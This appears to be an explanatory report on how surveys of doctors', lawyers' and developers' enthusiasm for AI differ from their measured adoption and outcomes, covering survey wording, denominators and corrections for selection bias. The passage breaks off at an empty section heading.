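# How professional surveys of AI enthusiasm compare with measured adoption and outcomes

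## What professionals are asked about AI and what can be measured

Professional associations, legal publishers and software companies regularly survey doctors, lawyers and software developers about artificial intelligence (AI), which in these surveys mostly means programs such as ChatGPT that write text or code on request. They ask whether respondents like the tools, whether they use them or plan to, and what they gain from them. Employers, investors and policymakers use the answers to judge how fast AI is spreading and how it affects professional work.

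Professionals' use of AI and their enthusiasm for it do not always move together, so enthusiasm can be a poor predictor of use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of its respondents who used AI tools rose from 62% to 79%, while the share with a positive view of them fell from 72% to 60%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The share with a positive view then rose slightly to 62% in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

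### From liking AI to results

Several steps lie between a professional's opinion of AI and any effect on the work:

1. Sentiment: how favourable, excited, worried or trusting people say they are about AI.
2. Stated plan: an answer that they expect to start using a tool by a certain date.
3. Any use: having used AI at least once for work in the period the question covers.
4. Regular use: using AI for work at least weekly.
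5. Share of tasks: how much of their work they do with AI.
6. Time saved: how much less time the same work takes.
7. Output: how much finished work they produce, and how good it is.
8. Earnings or, in medicine, patient health.

Outcomes are changes in the work or its results, such as time saved, output, earnings and patient health. Professionals' enthusiasm for AI can change without their use of it changing, and their use can change without affecting outcomes.

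Among doctors, enthusiasm for AI can be more common than use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 57% to 58% of respondents were enthusiastic about AI that documents visits or summarises patients' charts, and 28% had brought it into their practice. ("Augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI.) Only 23% of respondents owned any part of the practice they worked in, and for most of the rest, somebody else decides whether to buy the software.

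Use can rise while sentiment falls. Law360 Pulse, the business section of the legal news service Law360, runs a yearly AI survey. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reported that the share of law-firm respondents using AI three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Positive views fell from 73% to 51% among these frequent users, and from 38% to 16% among lawyers who used AI up to twice a week. An overall average can understate these declines because frequent users are more positive and their share grew.

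Lawyers moving between the groups could produce much of that apparent collapse. Suppose the keenest occasional users start using AI more often. If they are less keen than the existing frequent users, the average falls in both groups even though nobody has changed their mind. Law360 Pulse's *AI Survey* (2025) found that 35% of all law-firm respondents, including non-users, had a positive view. The 2026 equivalent works out at roughly 28% to 32%, assuming non-users were no more positive than occasional users. Frequent users contribute 24 points (51% of 47%) and everyone else contributes between 4 and 8. In samples of about 400 lawyers, a fall of three to seven points is hard to distinguish from no change.

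Some plans to use AI fall through because buying a tool takes a budget, a contract and often a security review. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 15% of respondents were "seriously considering" buying AI tools, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The survey figure doesn't show how many went on to buy. The conversion rate is the share of people who planned to start by a date and had done so by then, and calculating it requires going back to the same people after that date. People can also start using AI without planning to, when a supplier adds an AI feature to software their firm already has. Lawyers seem to like getting AI this way. In the *2026 Legal Industry Report* from 8am, which sells payment and practice-management software to law firms, 52% of respondents prioritized AI built into legal software they trust.

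Surveys that count any use of AI include occasional users. In the 2025 Law360 Pulse survey, 54% of lawyers were using generative AI for at least one purpose, but about 41% used it weekly and 27% used it three or more times a week. Four percent of those counted as current users later answered in the same survey that they never used it at work.

Someone who uses AI every day may use it for only one small task. Doctors in the American Medical Association's survey had adopted an average of 2.3 of the 17 uses listed. Among developers who work with AI, 67% have it write code in areas they know and 61% have it find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Once nearly everyone in a profession uses AI weekly, the regular-use figure can barely rise, and further growth happens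 in the share of tasks done with AI, which few surveys measure.

The time saved depends partly on that share. If a fraction *p* of the working week goes on tasks done with AI, and AI shortens those tasks by a fraction *s*, it saves *p* × *s* of the week. A lawyer who spends a fifth of a 40-hour week on drafting, and uses AI to cut that time by 30%, saves 6% of the week, or 2.4 hours. The value of *s* must include time spent checking and correcting the output, so it can be negative. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that 66% of developers complained of AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took longer. *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), from the legal research and news company Bloomberg Law, reports only modest gains in efficiency. Work can also improve without getting faster. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal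 professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that a third of respondents to the 8am survey said AI had raised the quality of their work even where it saved no hours.

Saved time increases output only if people spend it on more work and the next stage can handle the extra work. Code that one developer writes faster still waits for a colleague to review it. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, about 70% of respondents who used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) agreed that agents had cut the time they spent on particular tasks, and 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration in their team.

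Whether lawyers earn more from the time AI saves depends largely on pricing. A lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes in half the time has half as much to bill, unless new work fills the time or the price changes. Many solo and small firms have worked faster without earning more, according to the Texas Bar's *Legal Trends for Solo and Small Law Firms*, a summary of a software vendor's research. So far, only 6% of 8am respondents have said that clients asked for price cuts because of AI. The gap between time saved and outcomes is wider in medicine, where a doctor can finish her notes two hours earlier without any change in her patients' blood pressure.

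### The recurring surveys

Six organisations supply most of the survey figures on these professions. For each, the table shows the number of respondents in its most recent survey with a published count.

| Run by | Who answers | How they are reached |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | US doctors across specialties; 1,692 in 2026 | Voluntary participation; no recruitment method given |
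| American Bar Association, through its Legal Technology Resource Center | US lawyers in private practice; 512 in 2024 | From the association's own members, in an earlier edition |
| Bloomberg Law | Lawyers in firms and corporate legal departments; more than 700 in 2026 | No recruitment method given with the results |
| Law360 Pulse | Law-firm lawyers and, in the 2026 edition, in-house lawyers; 506 in 2026 | No recruitment method given with the results |
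| 8am | Legal professionals in many roles, mostly in North America; more than 1,300 in 2025 | Online; no recruitment method given with the results |
| Stack Overflow | People who write code, in 169 countries; 30,903 in 2026 | Its own website, blog and email list |

The right-hand column is the weak one. Stack Overflow is the most open about this, writing in the methodology of its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that the respondents are not a random sample. They are a convenience sample, meaning the organiser surveyed people who were easy to reach. This risks selection bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. For example, a developer who visits a programming website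 every day may well be quicker to try a new programming tool than one who never does.

The bar association starts from a better list, its own membership, but the survey's quality also depends on how many members reply. For one older edition, ABA Journal's *New ABA Techreport shows slight decrease in firms that budget for technology* reported a sample of 60,000 lawyers and a margin of error of 3.4%. That margin corresponds to about 830 responses, so the 60,000 must be the pool the association drew on, which implies a response rate of roughly one in seventy.

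Some of the organisers also have a commercial interest in AI. 8am's products for law firms include the kind of software its survey covers, and Stack Overflow licenses its archive of answers to companies that build AI. Their figures may still be right, and any bias could go in either direction, but these interests are a reason to check how they phrase a question before using the answer.

Most of these surveys question individuals, but Bloomberg Law also runs one in which firms report on themselves. All 40 firms that had at least 500 lawyers and described their technology said they used legal AI tools in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). A firm can truthfully say this even if only a few dozen of its lawyers have ever opened the tool.

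### Evidence to set beside the answers

Survey answers are the only evidence on sentiment and plans, but researchers can check answers about adoption and outcomes against records and experiments. Records provide measured use, meaning use that a system logged, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Usage logs are the most direct measure of use. The company that supplies a tool, or the employer that pays for it, can count who opened it, how often and for how long. These counts don't depend on people's memory or their wish to seem modern, but each log covers only one product. Nearly 70% of 8am respondents used general-purpose AI tools for work and 42% used tools made for lawyers, so logs from the specialised products alone would miss a large part of legal AI use.

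Insurance claims are a second record of AI use in medicine. US doctors and hospitals send insurers a claim for each service, with a standard code for what they did, and some AI services have their own codes. Claims are fairly complete for the services insurers pay for, because providers must file them to be paid, and they cover practices that would never fill in a questionnaire. But they don't record AI use that isn't billed separately, such as summarising research and standards of care, the most common use among doctors in the American Medical Association's survey.

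Researchers can also look for traces of AI in the work itself. Language models use certain words unusually often, and coding agents often sign the changes they make to a program, so researchers can estimate how much published writing or public code AI helped to produce. This method covers people who don't answer surveys, whichever tool they use. But it is indirect, since careful editing removes the traces, and a lawyer who asks a chatbot a question and then writes the brief herself leaves none.

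Randomised trials measure how using AI affects outcomes. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI and compare the results, so a difference between the groups is due to the AI rather than to more enthusiastic people choosing to use it. If researchers also ask participants how much time they think they saved, they can calculate the perception gap, which is the difference between the gain people believe in and the gain measured for the same people and tasks. However, a trial tests one tool, on certain tasks, at one date, and AI products change within months, about as long as a trial takes to run and publish.

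Official statistics on output, employment and pay measure final outcomes. Government agencies collect them in much the same way each year, from samples designed to represent the whole economy, which none of the six surveys can offer. But they are too coarse to isolate the effect of AI. If output per lawyer rises by 2% in a year, the figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was AI or an increase in merger work.

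### What a forecaster wants to know

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. It often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point. A forecaster of AI diffusion wants to know what share of a profession will use AI, for what, by when, and with what effect. Take ambient scribes, which are software that listens to a doctor's visit and drafts the note. A forecaster could ask what share of US doctors in active practice will use one in at least half their visits by the end of 2028, and how many minutes a day it will save them. The answer can be checked, unlike the answer to "Will doctors adopt AI?", which leaves out the share, use, date and effect.

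The definition of adoption affects its estimated date as much as its estimated level. In the Law360 Pulse series, 35% of lawyers used generative AI at all in 2024 and 54% did in 2025. The share using it three or more times a week was 27% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, each time a little below the share with any use a year earlier. Two forecasters who agreed about how lawyers used AI could therefore differ by more than a year on when half of them had adopted it, if one counted any use and the other counted frequent use.

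## Working out what an adoption figure counts

Published figures for AI use at work can differ several times over for the same country and the same year. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, a note by staff of the US Federal Reserve, compared US surveys from around mid-2024. Rates ranged from 5% to about 40% of firms and from 20% to 40% of workers, and the three economists put part of the spread down to measurement. Six questions, taken in this order, usually show what a figure counts:

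1. What exactly did the survey ask? "Use AI", "incorporate AI into your practice" and "use AI in producing goods or services" take in different people.
2. What period does the answer cover?
3. Which tools or tasks did the survey list? A longer list usually brings in more users.
4. Who is in the denominator: everyone who answered, or only people who already use AI?
5. Does the figure count people or organisations?
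6. Does it count only use, or also plans and awareness?

A difference in denominators between adoption figures is easy to miss. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites three figures for daily use of AI at work in the United States: 8% in mid-2025, 12% in November 2025 and 33% in December 2025. The first two are shares of all workers, while the 33% is a share of only those workers who use generative AI. In the November survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at all, so the 12% who used it daily were about 30% of users, which is close to the December figure.

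Stack Overflow's daily-use figures also have different denominators. In 2026, 73% of respondents who used AI coding assistants or agents used them daily. The 2025 figure was 47%, but that was a share of all respondents. Among those who used AI tools in 2025, about 60% used them daily, so the like-for-like rise is closer to 13 points than 26. Stack Overflow (2026) also reported on the survey's overview page that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but clarified in its blog post on the results that this was a share of daily AI users.

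### The American Medical Association's 81%

The association's main finding for 2026 was that over 80% of doctors use AI in a professional context. The underlying figure is 81%, which a chart label in the report describes as "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% of doctors who ticked at least one AI use from a list with the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered.

| | August 2023 | November 2024 | January–February 2026 |
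|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain what the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Commonest single use | – | 21% | 39% |

The 2024 headline figure shrinks the most. The American Medical Association's report on that year's survey, *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), gave 66% as the share of doctors who currently used AI for at least one of 15 listed purposes. In the breakdown the association published a year later, 48% had selected at least one.

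The choice of count also changes the shape of the trend. Over two intervals of about the same length, the headline figure rose by 28 points and then 15, while the share of respondents who ticked at least one use rose by 10 points and then 24. A forecaster fitting a logistic curve would conclude from the headline figures that the fastest growth was over by late 2024, but from the narrower count that it was not.

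Some of the uncertain doctors probably did use AI, so the fairest estimate is a range, 48% to 66% for 2024 and 72% to 81% for 2026, with the headline figures at the top. The association's claim that use has doubled since 2023 is roughly right at either end of the range, since even 72% is 1.9 times the 2023 figure of 38%.

The list of uses grew from 15 to 17 in 2026, adding clinical chatbots for patients and simulated patients for training. A longer list can raise but not lower the share of doctors who tick at least one use, though the effect here is probably small. The seven uses for which the association published 2026 figures account for about 1.8 of the 2.3 uses that the average respondent ticked, so on average about 5% of respondents ticked each of the other ten. Doctors who use any AI tick about three uses each, so few would have counted as users only because of a new item.

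The denominator matters more. Of the 1,692 doctors in the 2026 survey, 1,342 answered the question about use, and 72% of those said they used AI. The share among all 1,692 would be 57% if none of the other 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. In 2023 and 2024 the association counted only people who finished the questionnaire, but in 2026 it also included some who stopped partway. Its question about when doctors expected to start using a tool had an even smaller base, because it asked only those who had rated the tool relevant to their work.

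The association asked which uses doctors "currently incorporate into your practice", with no minimum frequency, so the 72% counts any use, not just regular use. "Your practice" could also mean either the doctor's own work or the organisation she works for, so a doctor whose hospital has bought a tool she never opens could reasonably tick it.

None of the individual uses comes near 72%. The most common, summarising medical research and standards of care, was at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. The 28% who use AI to document visits, charts or billing codes are a better starting point for forecasting the use of ambient scribes.

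### AI that doctors do not notice

So far the corrections have mostly lowered the figure, but surveys can also undercount use. Doctors can only report the AI they know about, and suppliers often build it into software that a practice already has. In its 2024 survey, the American Medical Association asked doctors how certain they were about whether they used AI-enabled tools, with separate questions for administrative and clinical work. The share who chose one of the three answers expressing some doubt, such as "I believe I do, but I'm not entirely sure", was 54% for administrative tools and 41% for clinical tools.

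A doctor who wrongly believes that her records system contains no AI will tick "none of the above", and the survey will count her as a non-user. If she later learns what the system does, the next survey will count her as a user even though her work hasn't changed. In 2026 the American Medical Association attributed the differences between years to growing adoption and possibly also to doctors getting better at recognising AI. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of doctors who were uncertain fell by nine points, while reported use rose by 24. If the whole nine-point fall came from doctors realising that they already used AI, it would account for nine of those 24 points.

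Whether to count AI that people use without noticing depends on the forecast. Somebody predicting how many doctors will choose to use an AI tool can leave it out, but predicting how much medical paperwork passes through AI requires including it, which takes the software suppliers' usage logs.

### Changes to Stack Overflow's question

From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Its headline figure combined respondents who used them with those who planned to start soon. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 84% were using or planning to use AI tools, up from 76% in 2024. Use alone rose from 62% to 79%. The 2025 headline therefore overstated use by five points. It also understated the growth in use by about half, because the share who only planned to start fell from 14% to 5%.

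The 2025 survey also divided "yes" into daily use, weekly use, and "monthly or infrequently". The last option was chosen by 14% of developers, some of whom might have said no to a plain yes-or-no question. If all of them would have said no under the old format, reported use would have risen only from 62% to 65%. That extreme is unlikely, but the new category could explain some of the 17-point rise.

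In 2026 the company made more changes to the question. It now covers respondents' "role at work" and not just their development process, it mentions agents, and respondents tick the kinds of AI tool they use. A programmer who used a chatbot only to tidy up emails had good reason to answer no in 2025 and yes in 2026.

The definition of a professional developer changed at the same time. Until 2025 it covered respondents who described themselves as "a developer by profession". Stack Overflow then dropped that question, so for 2026 Our World in Data counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. This probably adds people such as biologists who spend most of the week programming and removes engineering managers who no longer write much code. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures in that series therefore combines real growth with the effects of both changes.

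Changing the answer options can shift a figure even more than changing the question. Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025. The 2025 survey used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 most of the options began with "I trust it", followed by a condition, and 48% of respondents chose the one about output they can easily verify. Many people who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could have chosen that option without changing their minds. Only 23% said in 2026 that they trusted it for many tasks. Developers may well trust AI more than they did in 2025, but comparing the two figures can't establish that.

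Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of AI agents rose from 14% in the 2025 annual survey to 37% in a smaller, shorter survey in April 2026. Part of that rise could come from a change in the mix of jobs among respondents. In April, 52% of software architects and 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers and 28% of academic researchers. A change in mix could hardly explain the whole rise, since even the academic researchers were at twice the 2025 average, but it could account for several percentage points.

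### The Census Bureau's rewording

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Allen calculated that the share had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025 under the old wording, so the new wording added nearly two years' worth of growth.

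The old question did not count firms that use AI only in the office. Until October 2025, an American company whose marketing team wrote every advertisement with a chatbot could correctly have answered no. In the European Union's business survey, which asks what firms use AI for, 35% of firms using AI apply it to marketing and sales and about 21% to production.

No single conversion factor links the old series to the new one. The rewording raised the figure for professional services by 47% and the figure for manufacturing by 159%. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used a sensible method and estimated 34% for early 2025. They applied the European ratio between AI use for any purpose and AI use in production to American firms. The reworded question later produced half that estimate. The economists suggest this is partly because the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the Census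 Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. When the Bureau ran special editions with longer lists, more firms reported using AI.

A forecaster can use the new series if they start it in late 2025. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

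### Counting firms and counting people

In a hypothetical group of ten law firms, nine are solo practices without AI, and the tenth has 91 lawyers, 20 of whom use an AI tool that the firm bought. Ten percent of firms have adopted AI, 91% of lawyers work at a firm that has adopted it, and 20% of lawyers use it. A headline writer could call any of these figures the adoption rate among lawyers, which is one reason the published figures for the profession differ so much.

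The same thing happens in national statistics. Five figures from the end of 2025 describe AI use at work in the United States:

| Figure | What it counts | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms using AI in any business function | Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) |
| 32% | The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Real-Time Population Survey |
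| 54% | Workers at firms that use language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) |
| 78% | Workers at firms that use any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | Survey of Business Uncertainty |

The 32% comes from Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and Allen compares the other four figures. He thinks the largest source of disagreement is whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI.

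Weighting the Census Bureau's firms by employment raises its figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Bureau's figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from the list of seven technologies and from who answers each survey. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who, as Allen points out, may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. About one in ten of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI.

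The 32% and the 41% are also hard to reconcile. If both were right and "use" meant the same thing in each, at least nine workers in every hundred would be using AI at firms that report none. Some probably are, with chatbots that management didn't choose and doesn't think of as the firm's own. Early surveys found a good deal of such use, though Allen doubts it still explains much of the difference between surveys.

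For forecasts about a profession, the most useful figure is normally the share of individuals who use AI, and official statistics rarely provide it. About 33% of firms in the Census Bureau's professional services category used AI at the end of 2025, but that category combines lawyers with accountants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services companies, so the figure can't be compared with a survey of lawyers.

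### When two figures may be compared

Two adoption figures are comparable if a person or firm that had changed nothing would count the same way in both. The Census Bureau's figures for October and December 2025 are not comparable, because a firm that used AI only for marketing counted as a non-user in October and a user in December. The association's headline figures for 2023 and 2024 are not comparable either, because a doctor who didn't know what her practice offered could be included in the figure only in 2024. This test does not address selection bias, which would remain even if the question stayed the same.

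When two figures aren't comparable, both can often be recounted on the narrower definition, as with the association's 48% and 72%, or put on the same denominator. Otherwise it is safest to treat the series as broken at the change and use only the growth within each part. Surveys are more reliable for the direction of adoption than for its level. Those that Crane and colleagues reviewed gave widely different figures for how many people used AI, but every one that had run for long enough showed rapid growth.

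Several signs suggest that two figures don't belong together:

- The headline contains an "or", as in "using or planning to use" or "awareness or use".
- The figure jumps in the same year that the organiser changed the question, the answer options or the list of tools.
- One percentage is a share of respondents and the other is a share of users.
- Far fewer people answered the question than took the survey. In 2026, 14,428 of Stack Overflow's 30,903 respondents answered the question on sentiment.
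- One figure comes from managers describing their organisation and the other from people describing their own work.
- The organiser itself warns against the comparison, usually well away from the headline. The American Medical Association's warning that its changes "limit strict comparability" is on page 15 of its 2026 report.

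## Correcting for who answered

Selection bias can make a survey wrong about a profession even when the question is precise and the answers are counted correctly. The direction of the error depends on why people took part. Surveys of AI use probably overestimate it more often than not, but some biases lead to underestimates.

### Which way each bias pushes

People tend to answer surveys about things that interest them. A doctor who uses an AI tool every day has something to report, while one who has never tried it may decide that the survey isn't meant for her. This raises the reported rate of use. The effect on sentiment is harder to predict because committed opponents also want to be heard. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) invited readers to place themselves somewhere between "AI-pilled" and neo-Luddite. That appeals to both camps,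 but people without strong views may have stayed away.

People also give up on surveys partway. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 103 questions, and fewer than half of the participants answered the one on sentiment towards AI. The reported favourable share was 62%, but among all participants it could be anywhere from 29%, if nobody who left the question unanswered liked AI, to 82%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the figure depends on people who didn't answer.

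Recruiting through a product's own site can skew who answers a survey. Stack Overflow found its 2025 respondents mainly through its own channels, and fewer than 2% came from paid advertisements on Reddit. The OECD describes the survey's purpose as understanding the site's own users. Recruiting this way probably raised the survey's AI figures for years.

That may no longer be true. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% said that they visited the site less for simple questions, and developers who have stopped visiting are the least likely to have seen the invitation. Responses fell from 65,437 in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. If the people who left are mostly heavy AI users, the survey now undercounts them. It would then understate enthusiasm too, because 71% of daily users were favourable, compared with 62% of all respondents. But responses may also have fallen because people tired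 of a long questionnaire.

Sponsors who sell AI usually gain from a high figure, and they decide whom to invite, what to count and which result to put in the headline. *Three-fourths of Physicians Believe in AI* (2026), a blog post, cites a finding by Doximity that 94% of doctors were "using AI or interested". Doximity is an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools. In the American Medical Association's survey two months earlier, 72% reported at least one use. Much of the difference probably comes from Doximity's inclusion of doctors who were only interested.

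A survey sponsor can also have mixed interests. Stack Overflow sells companies a product that supplies their AI systems with trusted knowledge, so it benefits both when developers use AI and when they worry about its accuracy. Its 2025 survey results fitted that sales pitch well, but its 2026 headline was that trust in AI had soared.

Paying respondents brings in people with no interest in the subject, which should reduce the bias towards keen users. However, some paid respondents rush and click at random, which pulls percentages towards the middle, raising the figures for rare uses of AI and lowering those for common ones. People who regularly fill in online questionnaires for money also spend a lot of time online, and probably use AI more than their colleagues do. The net effect probably raises the figures for uncommon uses, but its direction for common ones is unclear.

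### Staff who hide their use

Some people use AI and don't admit it, which lowers the figure. The best evidence comes from students. Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said that they used it, but they put the share among their peers at about 90%. If everyone answered honestly and knew what the others did, the two figures would roughly agree. The researchers then asked a second group of students to explain the gap, and most pointed to shame and to fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*

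Imas thinks the true share is close to 90%, as he told Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). This is the top of the plausible range. KQED, a public broadcaster, says the students may have overestimated their peers' use, and the second group could only guess at other people's motives. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of 19 computing students, most hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. So some students do hide their AI use, but this also makes students' estimates of their classmates' use partly guesswork.

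The bias may reverse at work. Imas expects employees to overstate their AI use when their employers encourage it. A programmer whose manager tracks AI use has a reason to exaggerate, while a lawyer whose firm forbids chatbots has a reason to understate hers. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether employers encouraged or discouraged AI use at the time of the survey before deciding which way to adjust the results.

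### A simple correction

Suppose that 560 of 1,000 doctors use AI, and that 20% of the users and 10% of the non-users answer a survey. The organiser receives 112 answers from users and 44 from non-users, and reports that 72% of doctors use AI, when the true share is 56%.

The correction reverses this. If users are *k* times as likely to answer as non-users, a reported share *s* implies a true share of

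*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

The American Medical Association's 72% falls to about 63% at *k* = 1.5 and 56% at *k* = 2. The table applies the formula to other reported shares. The column for *k* = 0.75 covers surveys that heavy users are less likely to answer, as may now be true of Stack Overflow's.

| Reported share | True share if *k* = 0.75 | If *k* = 1.5 | If *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 34% | 21% | 16% |
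| 50% | 57% | 40% | 33% |
| 72% | 77% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 92% | 86% | 82% |

People who hide their AI use need a separate adjustment, because they did answer the survey. If a fraction *h* of users deny using AI and nobody exaggerates, dividing the reported share by 1 − *h* gives the true share among respondents. If a tenth of users hide their use, 72% becomes 80%. Correcting that 80% for the bias towards keen users, with *k* = 1.5, gives 73%, which is almost the original figure. A fairly small amount of hiding can therefore cancel a substantial bias towards keen users, and correcting only for that bias may make the estimate worse.

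The correction changes the estimated level of adoption much more than its growth. The share of doctors who ticked at least one use rose from 48% to 72% between November 2024 and early 2026. If users were twice as likely as non-users to answer (*k* = 2), the true shares would be 32% and 56%, so the rise would still be about 24 points. The odds of a doctor using AI (users divided by non-users) doubled roughly every ten months over this period, so a survey with *k* = 2 would show each level of adoption about ten months early. This holds only while *k* stays the same. If non-users become more willing to answer as AI becomes ordinary, *k* falls and the survey understates growth.

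### Why a larger sample does not help

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, published an exact formula for the error of a survey average in 2018:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that answered, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity measured. For a yes-or-no question where the true share of yes answers is *p*, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and using AI, and it is positive if users are more likely than non-users to answer.

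The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 of about a million US doctors, so the sampled fraction *f* is about 0.0017 and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 24. For a share near 72%, the standard deviation *σ* is about 0.45. A correlation of 0.01 then gives an error of 0.01 × 24 × 0.45, or about 11 points.

If about 2 of every thousand doctors who use AI answer the survey, compared with 1.2 of every thousand who don't use it (a *k* of about 1.7), the correlation between using AI and answering is about 0.01. A correlation that small would normally count as no relationship, but it makes 1,692 answers from a population of a million about as accurate as those of 17 doctors picked at random. In a random sample of 1,692, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 and an error of about 1 point.

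Doubling the number of respondents wouldn't change the error if AI users remained 1.7 times as likely to answer, because *ρ* would rise as the square root fell. The published margin of error would shrink, however, so readers would become more confident in an equally inaccurate estimate.

### The surveys that overstated vaccination

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of error because they need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States is a well-documented exception. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses. By the end of May 2021, the largest survey put uptake among adults at 70%, while the CDC's count gave 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim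 to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The last column of the table gives the value of *k* that would produce each survey's error if the true share was 53%.

| Survey | How it found people | Responses per round | Overestimate in May 2021 | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | About 250,000 | 17 points | 2.1 |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households on an official address list | About 75,000 | 14 points | 1.8 |
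| Axios–Ipsos | A panel that Ipsos recruits by post | About 1,000 | 4 points | 1.2 |

The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, was the most accurate. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than a random sample of ten people. Small size alone doesn't make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos recruited more carefully and gave tablets to panel members who had no internet at home. In one round, dropping those 21 people, about 1% of the sample, would have raised its vaccination estimate by half a point.

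Weighting did not remove the error in the large surveys. It counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age or education. The Census survey weighted on education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high in late May. The weighting could not correct for vaccinated people being more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. A survey of doctors that matches the profession on specialty and region has the same problem if the AI enthusiasts within each specialty are more likely to reply.

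The surveys also exaggerated the trend, because their errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. The errors could have grown even if the bias in who responded stayed the same. At a constant *k* of 2, a true uptake of 5% would appear as about 10%, and a true 53% as 69%, so the error would grow from under 5 points to 16. The error is largest when a little under half of the population has adopted, and then shrinks. Surveys can therefore overstate growth early in a profession's adoption of AI and understate it later.

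Surveys in other countries also misestimated vaccination rates, though not always in the same direction. In India, a large Facebook survey was too high by an average of 37 percentage points and a much smaller designed survey by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The German study *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with vaccination records and found errors from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Of the 29 surveys with a statistically significant error, 24 were too high. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, so a forecaster can't assume that every voluntary survey overstates the true rate.

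*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American study, objects that Meng's correlation doesn't separate bias in who answers from other kinds of error, and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first point is right, and Bradley and colleagues accept it. A correlation calculated from the total error also includes the effects of misread questions and false answers. The implied values of *k* in the table have the same weakness, but they are still useful because a forecaster correcting a survey of AI use needs to allow for all these errors together.

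### Putting limits on *k*

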